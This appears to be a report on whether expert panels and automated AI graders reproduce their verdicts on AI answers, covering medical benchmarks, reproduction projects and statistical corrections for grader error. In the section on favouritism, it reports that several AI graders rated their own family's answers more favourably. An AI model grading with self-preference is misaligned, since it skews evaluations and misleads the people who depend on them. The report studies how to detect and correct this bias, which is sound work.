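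The answer also depends on what counts as "the same result". *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics* (2022) cites a distinction between reproducing a value, a finding and a conclusion. If one panel gives two models error rates of 3% and 4%, and another gives them 4.5% and 5.5%, the second panel has reproduced the finding that the first model is better, but not the values. Organisers should say beforehand which of these they expect a second panel to reproduce and how large a difference they would accept. If physicians varied in leniency as much as they did in HealthBench, two panels of three rating the same 1,000 cases would differ by more than five percentage points about a third of the time, even if both followed the protocol perfectly.

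### Two groups of physicians and 82,500 decisions

*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test with 2,500 Chinese medical cases, includes the largest comparison of this kind for AI answers. Each case has 30 criteria that an answer either meets or does not. Two separately organised groups of physicians judged 11 AI models' answers to 250 of the cases, which gave 82,500 matched decisions. One group had 90 physicians, 80 of them residents (doctors still in training). The other had 45 physicians, who were more senior and included no residents.

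The two groups marked similar shares of the criteria as met, 51.0% and 54.3%, but they agreed less well on individual criteria. Their macro-F1 ranged from 0.706 to 0.837, depending on which model had written the answers.

Macro-F1 measures how well two sets of verdicts match. For the verdict "met", the F1 score is:

F1(met) = 2 × criteria both groups marked met / (criteria one group marked met + criteria the other marked met)

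The F1 score for "not met" uses the same formula, and macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. Macro-F1 is 1 if the groups agree on every criterion. Because both verdicts count equally, two groups cannot get a high score just by agreeing on the more common verdict.

The next table shows one way in which 1,000 decisions could produce the published totals.

| | Group B: met | Group B: not met | Total |
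|---|---|---|---|
| Group A: met | 412 | 98 | 510 |
| Group A: not met | 131 | 359 | 490 |
| Total | 543 | 457 | 1,000 |

F1 is 0.78 for "met" and 0.76 for "not met", so macro-F1 is 0.77, the middle of the reported range. The groups give opposite verdicts on 229 criteria, but the number they mark as met differs by only 33 because most of the disagreements cancel out. Two groups could each mark half the criteria as met and still disagree on every criterion.

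Macro-F1 is close to percent agreement when the two verdicts are about equally common. If they were about equally common for each model, the groups agreed on roughly 71% to 84% of criteria, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.4 to 0.7.

Agreement on single answers could be much worse. For a case about a patient with diabetes, dizziness, chest tightness and high blood pressure, the groups' macro-F1 was 0.921 for Grok 4.1 Fast's answer but only 0.253 for Claude Opus 4.6's. A score of 0.253 means the groups agreed on at most about a third of the criteria. According to Zheng and colleagues, the Claude answer covered the right topics in general terms, and the physicians differed on whether that satisfied criteria that asked for specific instructions, such as when to seek emergency care. This is another dispute about thresholds, which a clearer rule might settle.

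The two groups also differed in seniority, so the comparison does not show how well a second panel of similar physicians would have matched the first. Many of the criteria concern what an answer should include, so agreement on purely factual claims could be higher or lower.

Zheng and colleagues do not report how each group of physicians ranked the 11 models, and similar totals do not guarantee similar rankings. Their rank correlation of 0.791 compares two automated graders. Under the main automated grader, the models' scores ranged from 39.6% to 52.1%, so neighbouring models were only about 1.3 points apart on average. A group that was equally lenient to every model would not change the order, but if it was two points more generous to one model than to its neighbour, the two could easily swap places. Publishing each group's score for each model would show whether the rankings agree.

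### Three panels for the same operation

Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998) ran a cleaner test of the RAND/UCLA appropriateness method in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse of Medical Procedures*. They studied hysterectomy and coronary revascularisation, which restores blood flow to the heart. For each procedure, they set up three panels of nine experts from several disciplines, chosen at random from specialty societies' nominees. The panels worked independently and rated the same clinical scenarios from 1 to 9.

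| Judgement | Agreement among the panels | Three-way kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Coronary revascularisation is inappropriate | 94% to 96% | 0.52 |
| Coronary revascularisation is necessary | 92% to 93% | 0.83 |
| Hysterectomy is inappropriate | 70% to 88% | 0.51 |

The kappas for inappropriate use are nearly the same for the two procedures, although the coronary panels agreed much more often. This is probably because the panels considered few of the coronary scenarios inappropriate. The published figures imply about 5%, compared with at least a third for hysterectomy.

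Shekelle and colleagues then applied each panel's criteria to real patients who had undergone the procedures. The proportion of operations classified as inappropriate varied by 100% between panels, while the proportion classified as necessary varied by 20%. The 100% figure presumably means that twice as many operations were inappropriate by one panel's criteria as by another's. This can happen even when panels nearly always agree. If one panel classifies 4% of operations as inappropriate and another classifies the same 4% plus a further 4%, they agree on 96% of operations. Two panels checking AI claims could likewise report error rates of 3% and 6% while agreeing on 97% of the claims.

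Panels' agreement on a set of scenarios can also differ from their agreement on the cases that occur in practice. In *Reproducibility of measures of overuse of cataract surgery by three physician panels*, the panels scored 2,894 scenarios, but only 259 were needed to classify 1,020 real operations. If panels disagree mostly about the common scenarios, their average agreement across all scenarios will overstate their agreement on real cases. A second panel for AI answers should therefore rate a random sample of the claims that models make, or the organisers should weight its verdicts by how often each kind of claim occurs.

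Shekelle and colleagues concluded that the method could help to compare groups of patients but should not by itself direct the care of individuals. A later review that Shekelle co-wrote, *The appropriateness method has acceptable reliability and validity for assessing overuse and underuse of surgery* (Lawson, Gibbons and colleagues, 2012), was more favourable. The two views are compatible if "acceptable" refers to comparisons between groups. For AI answers, the equivalent would be to trust one panel's comparison of two models more than its exact error rates or its verdict on a single disputed claim.

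### Repeating experiments in language research

ReproHum, a project involving about 20 laboratories, set out to repeat experiments in which people had judged computer-generated text. *Common Flaws in NLP Evaluation Experiments* (Reiter, 2024) reports that none of the papers the team considered contained enough detail to repeat the experiment, and that only 13% of authors were willing and able to supply the missing details.

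In *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) also reported flaws in all but one of the experiments they had selected and could examine closely. These included code that loaded the wrong outputs for raters to judge, participants or responses excluded without a rule set in advance, and published numbers that did not match the data.

Some gaps remained even after the original researchers had agreed to help. One paper showed its scores only in a bar chart, so the laboratory repeating the experiment estimated them by counting pixels. For some experiments, nobody could supply all the individual verdicts, so they couldn't be compared one by one. The project team first tried to copy every detail of the originals, but later decided that a sound experiment should give the same result despite small differences. Where the original procedure was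 unclear, the team had the laboratories agree on a sensible solution.

The latest results are in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025). The paper measures how much repeated scores differ with a coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean, corrected for small samples. It classes values up to about 10 as good, values from 10 to about 30 as medium, and higher values as poor. The table shows the six experiments that laboratories repeated in this round, two of them twice.

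| What people judged | Raters in each repeat | Coefficient of variation | Pairs of systems in the original order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness of summaries | 7 | 1.1 | 6 of 6 |
| Which paraphrase was closer in meaning | 120 | 4.1 | 6 of 6 in both repeats |
| Readability of questions and answers | 5 | 25.9 | 3 of 3 |
| Whether a rewritten sentence kept its meaning | 6 | 29.9 | 6 of 15 |
| Overall quality of summaries | 4 | 33.9 | 1 of 1, then 0 of 1 |
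| Whether scientific definitions contained errors | 2 | 58.7 | 1 of 3 |

A second group of raters can reproduce a ranking without reproducing the scores. In the readability experiment, the second group scored all three systems 0.6 to 0.9 points lower on a five-point scale but ranked them in the same order.

The experiment on scientific definitions is the closest to an expert panel checking facts, and it had the worst result. Each time, two people with internet access judged whether definitions from three AI systems contained errors. The original pair agreed that there was an error in 16%, 33% and 67% of the three systems' definitions. The second pair's figures were 57%, 51% and 54%, so the large differences between the systems disappeared.

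The usual agreement statistics would not have predicted this failure. The published figures imply that the two people in the original pair gave the same verdict on about 80% of definitions, and the two in the second pair on about 76%, yet the pairs reached very different results. When Belz and colleagues gave the task to AI models, the models ranked the systems in the same order as the original pair. This makes the original result more plausible, but it does not show which verdicts were correct.

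Across 26 experiments from 2023 to 2025, the coefficient of variation was good for eight, medium for 13 and poor for five. Repeats tended to match the original more closely when there were more raters, fewer possible responses and simpler judgements. Comparing two texts also gave more consistent results than scoring each separately (an average coefficient of 16 compared with 23). But the experiments differed in many ways at once, so the cause of the closer matches is unclear. The experiments mostly concerned writing quality. The original researchers had also all agreed to cooperate, so a random selection of published experiments might reproduce less well.

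When errors are rare, the coefficient depends heavily on whether the panels report false claims or true ones. If two panels find that 2% and 3% of a model's claims are false, the coefficient is about 40, which counts as poor. If they report the same results as 98% and 97% true, it is about 1, which counts as excellent. For factual accuracy, the difference in percentage points, with a confidence interval, is easier to interpret.

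### What another team needs

Thomson, Reiter and colleagues (2025) point out that identical experiments can give different results because of the particular items or raters in each sample, or because of poor practice. Readers can distinguish these causes only if the organisers publish enough detail. What the organisers need to publish depends on what a second team wants to repeat.

| To repeat | The other team needs |
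|---|---|
| The analysis | First-round verdicts with a stable code for each rater, abstentions, exclusions, adjudications, later verdicts and the analysis code |
| The rating of the same answers | The exact answers and claims that raters saw, every version of the instructions, the raters' qualifications and recruitment, and the evidence they consulted |
| The whole study | All of the above, the questions and how the organisers chose them, and the model's exact version, settings, tools and date of use |

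The organisers should save the answers as they appeared on the raters' screens, because these may differ from the model's original output. Pandita and colleagues note that standard datasets often lack stable rater codes. For adjudicated claims, the team running the second panel also needs the rule used to select them for adjudication.

If the organisers revise the instructions partway through, raters may judge the first hundred claims under a different rule from the rest. The organisers should therefore record which version of the instructions applied to each verdict. They should also publish the worked examples from training and any answers they gave to raters' questions. Otherwise a second panel would have only the written rubric, without the extra guidance the first panel received.

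ReproHum's laboratories described each experiment in a standard form, the Human Evaluation Datasheet, before they collected any ratings. The form covers the number of raters, the responses they could give, and whether they judged a text on its own, against an input or against outside knowledge. For the experiment on scientific definitions, it listed two raters who gave yes-or-no judgements of correctness against an external reference. Because the entries were standard, Belz and colleagues could compare experiments that used different names for similar qualities. The datasheet describes how a panel worked, but another team also needs the panel's verdicts to check the result.

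### Registering the plan in advance

Preregistration means filing a dated plan in a public registry before collecting data. For an expert panel, the plan would state the main score, the number of raters and answers, and the rules for exclusions, abstentions, adjudication and contested claims.

The date matters when organisers exclude raters. Suppose five raters flag 2%, 3%, 3%, 4% and 8% of a model's claims, an average of 4%. If the organisers drop the last rater, the average falls to 3%. They may have a good reason, such as the rater's high false-alarm rate on seed questions, but readers can reasonably doubt it if the organisers chose the exclusion rule after seeing how it changed the score. Registering a limit on false alarms beforehand would remove that doubt. The same applies to the choice between strict and lenient scoring, which halved the main difference in ClinicalBench.

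The best time to register the plan is after the pilot, once the rubric is final, and before the main ratings begin. The organisers can still change the plan if something goes wrong, as long as they report the change, its date and the result under the original plan. Preregistration lets readers distinguish the planned analysis from analyses the organisers thought of later, but it cannot make up for a vague rubric or an unsuitable panel.

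The plan for a repeat study should also say what would count as a failure. For example, it could predict that the difference between the two models will have the same sign and that each error rate will be within two points of the original. A prediction that the second panel will "broadly agree" is too vague to test. The team should first check that its panel is large enough to measure the error rates that precisely.

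### Protecting raters and patients

Publishing all the data can conflict with privacy. A rater code offers little protection if the same file describes the rater as the panel's only vascular surgeon from Norway. The organisers can report broad categories of specialty and experience, keep the list linking names to codes separate, and check written reasons for identifying details. If the questions come from real patients, the organisers also need to remove details that could identify the patients. If removing those details would make an answer impossible to judge, the organisers can share the data only with researchers who sign an agreement.

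ClinConsensus publishes its 900 easiest cases, their 27,000 criteria and the evaluation code. Researchers can request all 2,500 cases and the reference answers under an agreement that allows only non-commercial research. The team withholds its source files and the physicians' identities.

This is generous compared with what ReproHum encountered, and it lets another team test new models on the same cases. But the list of released material includes neither the AI models' answers nor the physicians' individual verdicts, so nobody outside the project can have new physicians rate the same answers or recalculate the agreement between the two groups. Releasing the verdicts with anonymous rater codes would fill much of this gap without identifying the physicians.

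### When the model or the facts change

Companies withdraw old AI models and update others, sometimes without changing the name. *What Limits Us?* (2026), a study of the limitations that language researchers report in their papers, quotes a team who warned that their GPT-4 results might be hard to reproduce if the service changed. Two versions of the ClinConsensus paper tested a model called Qwen3-Max, but the first used a release from September 2025 and the second one from January 2026.

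Rankings can change a great deal between versions of a study. Baichuan M3 came 14th of 15 models in the earlier version of ClinConsensus and second of 11 in the later one. The researchers had raised the scoring threshold from 7 criteria to 10, but both thresholds gave the same ranking in the later version, so the threshold change is unlikely to explain the shift. The earlier paper lists the model as "Baichuan-M3-Plus", which may have been a different release. Changes to the cases or to the automated grader's instructions could also have contributed. Another team would need the stored answers from both versions to find the cause.

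Even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same question, because most chatbots choose their words partly at random. With only one answer per question, researchers cannot distinguish an occasional slip from a consistent error. Collecting several answers to some of the questions would show how much of the difference between two studies comes from this randomness. Later models may also have been trained on published questions, so a repeat study can include new questions of the same kind to check whether the model does better only on the published ones.

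Facts can also change between panels. If a model correctly says that a disease has no approved drug and a regulator later approves one, a second panel using current sources will mark the claim false, and the organisers may mistake this for disagreement between the panels. The organisers should therefore record the date of each answer and verdict and save copies of the evidence, because web pages change and disappear. The second panel can then give each claim two verdicts, one based on what was known when the model answered and one based on what is known now.

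The verdict based on the evidence available at the time shows whether the panels agree, and the verdict based on current evidence shows whether the stored answer is still safe to use. If the second panel marks 50 of 1,000 claims false by current evidence but only 35 by the evidence available at the time, 15 of the errors come from new information, and the 35 is the figure to compare with the original panel's score. If a journal retracts a trial that the first panel relied on, the organisers can publish a dated correction and keep the original verdict on file, so readers can see what the panel decided and what researchers learned afterwards.

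## What automated graders can take over from the panel

A panel's verdicts cover only the answers it rated, so each new AI model needs another round of expert work. In a rival proposal, the experts write a rubric and test it on a sample of claims. An automated grader (an AI model) then applies the rubric to the remaining claims, and the experts audit the result.

The main advantage of automated graders is scale. Wilde and colleagues scored four AI models on 3,135 prompts, and the answers contained about 190,000 claims. At five minutes per claim, one person would need about 16,000 hours to check them. In *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases* (Zhao, Oh and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4 and GPT-4o compared each answer with a reference answer in under two seconds, for less than one US cent. Graders that have to search for evidence cost more. The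 grader in *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), which checks claims against research papers, cost $1.16 per claim.

An automated grader also usually applies the rubric in much the same way each time. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the grading 50 times, the scores hardly changed on average. But for one answer, which physicians had rated 5 out of 5, GPT-4o gave a 5 in 52% of runs, a 3 in 14% and a 1 in 34%.

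The greater risk is that a grader repeats the same error. If one of 20 experts takes "approved" to mean "approved in the United States", only that expert's verdicts are affected. A grader with the same misunderstanding will flag every claim about a drug approved only in Europe, and grading more claims won't average the error away, just as it wouldn't on a panel with a single rater.

### What the NewsBench results show

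The NewsBench grader for factual claims used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 and could search the web. Wilde and colleagues refined its instructions on about 200 claims that experts had labelled, then tested it on about 300 new ones. Its macro-F1 was 0.69, the lowest for any judgement in the project, compared with 0.85 for the political neutrality grader. The experts had also agreed least about factual claims, so an unclear standard may have lowered both their agreement and the grader's score.

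If 20% of the test claims were false, as the researchers intended, the published averages imply that the grader caught about 77% of the false claims but also flagged 27% of the true ones. With that many false alarms on ordinary claims, it would have reported error rates above 25%. Yet the rates it reported for the four AI models were between 0.85% and 4.3%. The test claims were probably much harder than ordinary ones, or the grader worked differently in the final evaluation. In either case, the test does not show how accurate the published error rates are. Experts would have to check a random sample of the 190,000 claims to find out.

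Senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 claims that the grader had marked false and the experts had marked true. In 60% of cases, the grader's label was correct or the claim was meaningfully ambiguous. Some of the grader's apparent mistakes were therefore the experts' mistakes, so a panel's label should not automatically count as the truth. But the 60% overstates how often the experts were wrong, because it includes ambiguous claims, which the rubric told raters to count as true and the grader therefore mislabeled.

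The review also covered only one of the four possible combinations of verdicts.

| Grader's verdict | Experts' verdict | What a review could find | Reviewed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | True | Errors the experts missed | Yes |
| True | False | Errors the grader missed, or the experts' false alarms | No |
| True | True | Errors that both missed | No |
| False | False | True claims that both rejected | No |

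Every disagreement already counts against the grader, so reviewing only the disagreements can only raise its score. As with two human raters, a fair review would also sample claims on which the grader and the panel agree, cover all four groups, and hide which verdict came from the grader.

### Experts who audit a grader

Huang and colleagues tested how many errors experts miss. They had PhD-level specialists check sentences from long AI-written reports on the specialists' own research fields. The sentences included 143 seeds, which were test items with known answers, and 120 of these contained planted errors. The specialists knew that some sentences were seeds, but not which ones. They judged only 60.8% of the seeds correctly, whereas rejecting every seed would have scored 84%. The specialists therefore missed many planted errors, but the result doesn't show that they got 39% of ordinary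 claims wrong.

The specialists then saw an AI grader's verdicts and evidence, and could revise their own verdicts. In the first round, they corrected their verdicts on 32 seeds that the grader had judged correctly and changed four correct verdicts to wrong ones. Their accuracy rose to 80.4%, above the grader's 73%. After two more rounds with stronger graders, it reached 90.9%. No comparison group rechecked the claims without a grader, so some of this gain may have come from taking a second look.

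All 16 seeds that both the specialists and the first grader had misjudged were still wrong after that round. A grader can therefore help experts find their mistakes, but it is unlikely to help them find the ones it also makes.

### Matching physicians more closely than they match each other

In ClinConsensus, Zheng and colleagues compared three automated graders with the study's two groups of physicians. One grader was Qwen3-8B, a small model the researchers trained on about 52,000 of the physicians' decisions. The table shows macro-F1 on answers from 11 AI models not included in the training.

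| Grader | Against the group of 90 | Against the group of 45 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.779 | 0.738 | 0.759 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 0.782 | 0.771 | 0.777 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on physicians' decisions | 0.844 | 0.808 | 0.826 |

The two groups of physicians averaged 0.772 against each other, so the trained grader matched each group better than the groups matched one another. It could do this without judging answers better than physicians do. Suppose there is a typical verdict on each criterion, and each group departs from it at random 15% of the time. The groups will agree on 74.5% of criteria, but a grader that always gives the typical verdict will match each group on 85%, even though it is wrong whenever the typical verdict is wrong.

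The trained grader may also have learned the habits of these particular physicians. Its training answers appear to come from the same 250 cases and the same two groups as the test answers. To test whether it is more accurate than a physician, the researchers would need criteria whose correct verdicts they had established independently.

GPT-5.1 was much stricter than the physicians. It marked 36.9% of the criteria as met, compared with 51.0% and 54.3% for the two groups of physicians. Switching from physicians to GPT-5.1 without correcting for this would make every model look worse.

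### Favouritism, abstention and rankings

In the German study, the best automated grader agreed with the panel almost as closely as a single physician did. Philipp and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash had a kappa of 0.694 with the panel's majority verdicts, while a single physician averaged 0.709 with the majority of the other nine. Newer models have since overtaken the graders in these studies, so current ones may match experts more closely.

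Four of the five graders that judged their own answers marked them correct more often than graders from other model families did, by 8 to 16 percentage points. The fifth marked its own answers correct about four points less often. But the comparison did not subtract each grader's general leniency, so a grader that scored every model too high would also seem to show self-preference. In Zhao and colleagues' rare-disease study, several graders scored their own family's answers higher than physicians did, but they scored other models' answers too high as well. Organisers can separate self-preference from general leniency by comparing a grader's scores with experts' scores on answers from several families. If possible, they should also choose a grader from a different family than the models under test.

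Automated graders also rarely abstain from judging an answer. The physicians' median abstention rate rose from 2.7% on the easiest questions to 13.7% on the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the two graders closest to the physicians, could also abstain but never did on 19,000 answers.

Like human raters, automated graders can disagree about individual answers and still rank models similarly. In *WHBench* (Maurya, Govindgari and Kumar, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 graded 22 AI models' answers to questions about women's health. The graders chose the same label (correct, partially correct or incorrect) only 51.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.238, but their rankings of the models had a rank correlation of 0.916. Averaging each model's score over about 140 answers cancelled much of the noise, and the averages ranged widely, from 35% to 72%.

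This is weaker evidence about models with similar scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the main grader, ranked itself second with 67.1% and GPT-5.4 third with 66.8%. Even a slight bias towards its own answers could have decided that order. Clinicians wrote the reference answers but did not grade all the responses, so the two graders may also share errors that the rank correlation would not show.

### Correcting the score with a random audit

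If a grader's errors are measurable, organisers can use its verdicts without trusting them. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes a method that measures the grader's systematic error on a small set of human labels and subtracts it from the score:

corrected error rate = grader's flag rate − (grader's flag rate in the audit − experts' flag rate in the audit)

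The audit has to be a random sample of the same kind of claims, including those the grader passed. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two people judged 300 automatically labeled claims without seeing the labels. Where the two agreed, they confirmed 97% of the "supported" labels but only 65% of the "unsupported" ones. Suppose a grader with these rates flags 50 of 1,000 claims. About 33 of the flags are right, but the 950 passed claims contain another 29 errors. Experts who checked only the flags would lower the estimated error rate from 5% to 3.3%, although the true rate is about 6.1%.

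*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance of the corrected score, which leads to this standard error:

SE = √[p(1 − p)/n + (d − b²)/m]

The grader flags a share *p* of *n* claims, and experts audit *m* other claims. In the audit, the grader and the experts disagree on a share *d* of claims, and their flag rates differ by *b*. The next table applies the formula to two hypothetical graders that each judge 10,000 claims, with an audit of 500 more.

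| | Weaker grader | Better grader |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 6% | 5% |
| Audited claims that both flag | 16 | 18 |
| Audited claims that only the grader flags | 14 | 7 |
| Audited claims that only the experts flag | 4 | 2 |
| Corrected error rate | 4% ± 1.7 points | 4% ± 1.2 points |
| Experts' audit alone | 4% ± 1.7 points | 4% ± 1.7 points |

The weaker grader's 10,000 verdicts do not make the audit more precise. The better grader's verdicts make it as precise as an audit in which experts alone rate about 950 claims. Organisers can therefore use a pilot audit to decide whether a grader is worth using.

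Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, prefer the correction based on hit rates and false-alarm rates, which an earlier section applied to human raters. It works even if the audit contains a different proportion of false claims from the main set, so the organisers can add false claims to the audit to measure the hit rate. But the corrected estimate is more precise than one from the experts' ratings alone only if the grader is very accurate. If 3% of claims are false and the audit is random, their formula implies that a grader equally accurate on true and false claims must judge about 97% of both correctly. In their test on people's preferences between chatbot answers, none of seven graders was accurate enough to improve on human ratings alone, though GPT-4.1-mini was on another test.

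The correction also assumes that the grader's hit and false-alarm rates stay the same. If they change, the correction can give impossible results. For example, applying the rough rates from NewsBench's test to the highest published error rate, 4.3%, would give a corrected rate of about minus 45%.

Both corrections treat the experts' verdicts as correct, so errors that the experts miss remain in the score. The audit should therefore use the panel's best procedures, with several raters per claim, required sources and some hidden seeds. The grader's evidence helped the specialists in the DeepFact study, but as with any other AI tool, auditors should look at it only after recording their own verdicts.

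### Escalating uncertain claims and retesting the grader

A random audit corrects the overall score but leaves most individual verdicts unchecked. Organisers who publish verdicts on single claims also need to send doubtful verdicts to experts. The best graders in the German study never abstained, so organisers need other signs of doubt, such as disagreement between graders from different model families, a verdict that changes between runs, or a missing source.

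The organisers should test whether these signs predict the grader's errors. If the rule escalates 10% of claims and those claims contain 60% of the errors, it makes good use of the experts' time. If they contain only 10% of the errors, the rule is no better than choosing claims at random. The organisers should keep the escalated claims separate from the random audit, because these claims are harder than average and would distort the correction.

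The organisers need to retest the grader whenever its underlying model, instructions or search tool changes. They can run the new version on stored claims with known verdicts. If the old version flagged 4% of these claims and the new one flags 6%, the grader has changed, and an apparent decline in the rated models may not be real. The organisers should keep some of these claims out of development, because repeated adjustments can fit the grader to its test set.

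A grader needs a new audit when it is used on a new model, even if the grader itself hasn't changed, because a grader that catches a weak model's obvious errors may miss a strong model's subtler ones. Huang and colleagues also number each version of the reference labels and schedule a new expert audit once updates have changed more than 5% of the verdicts, since many small revisions could otherwise shift the labels towards the graders' own tendencies.
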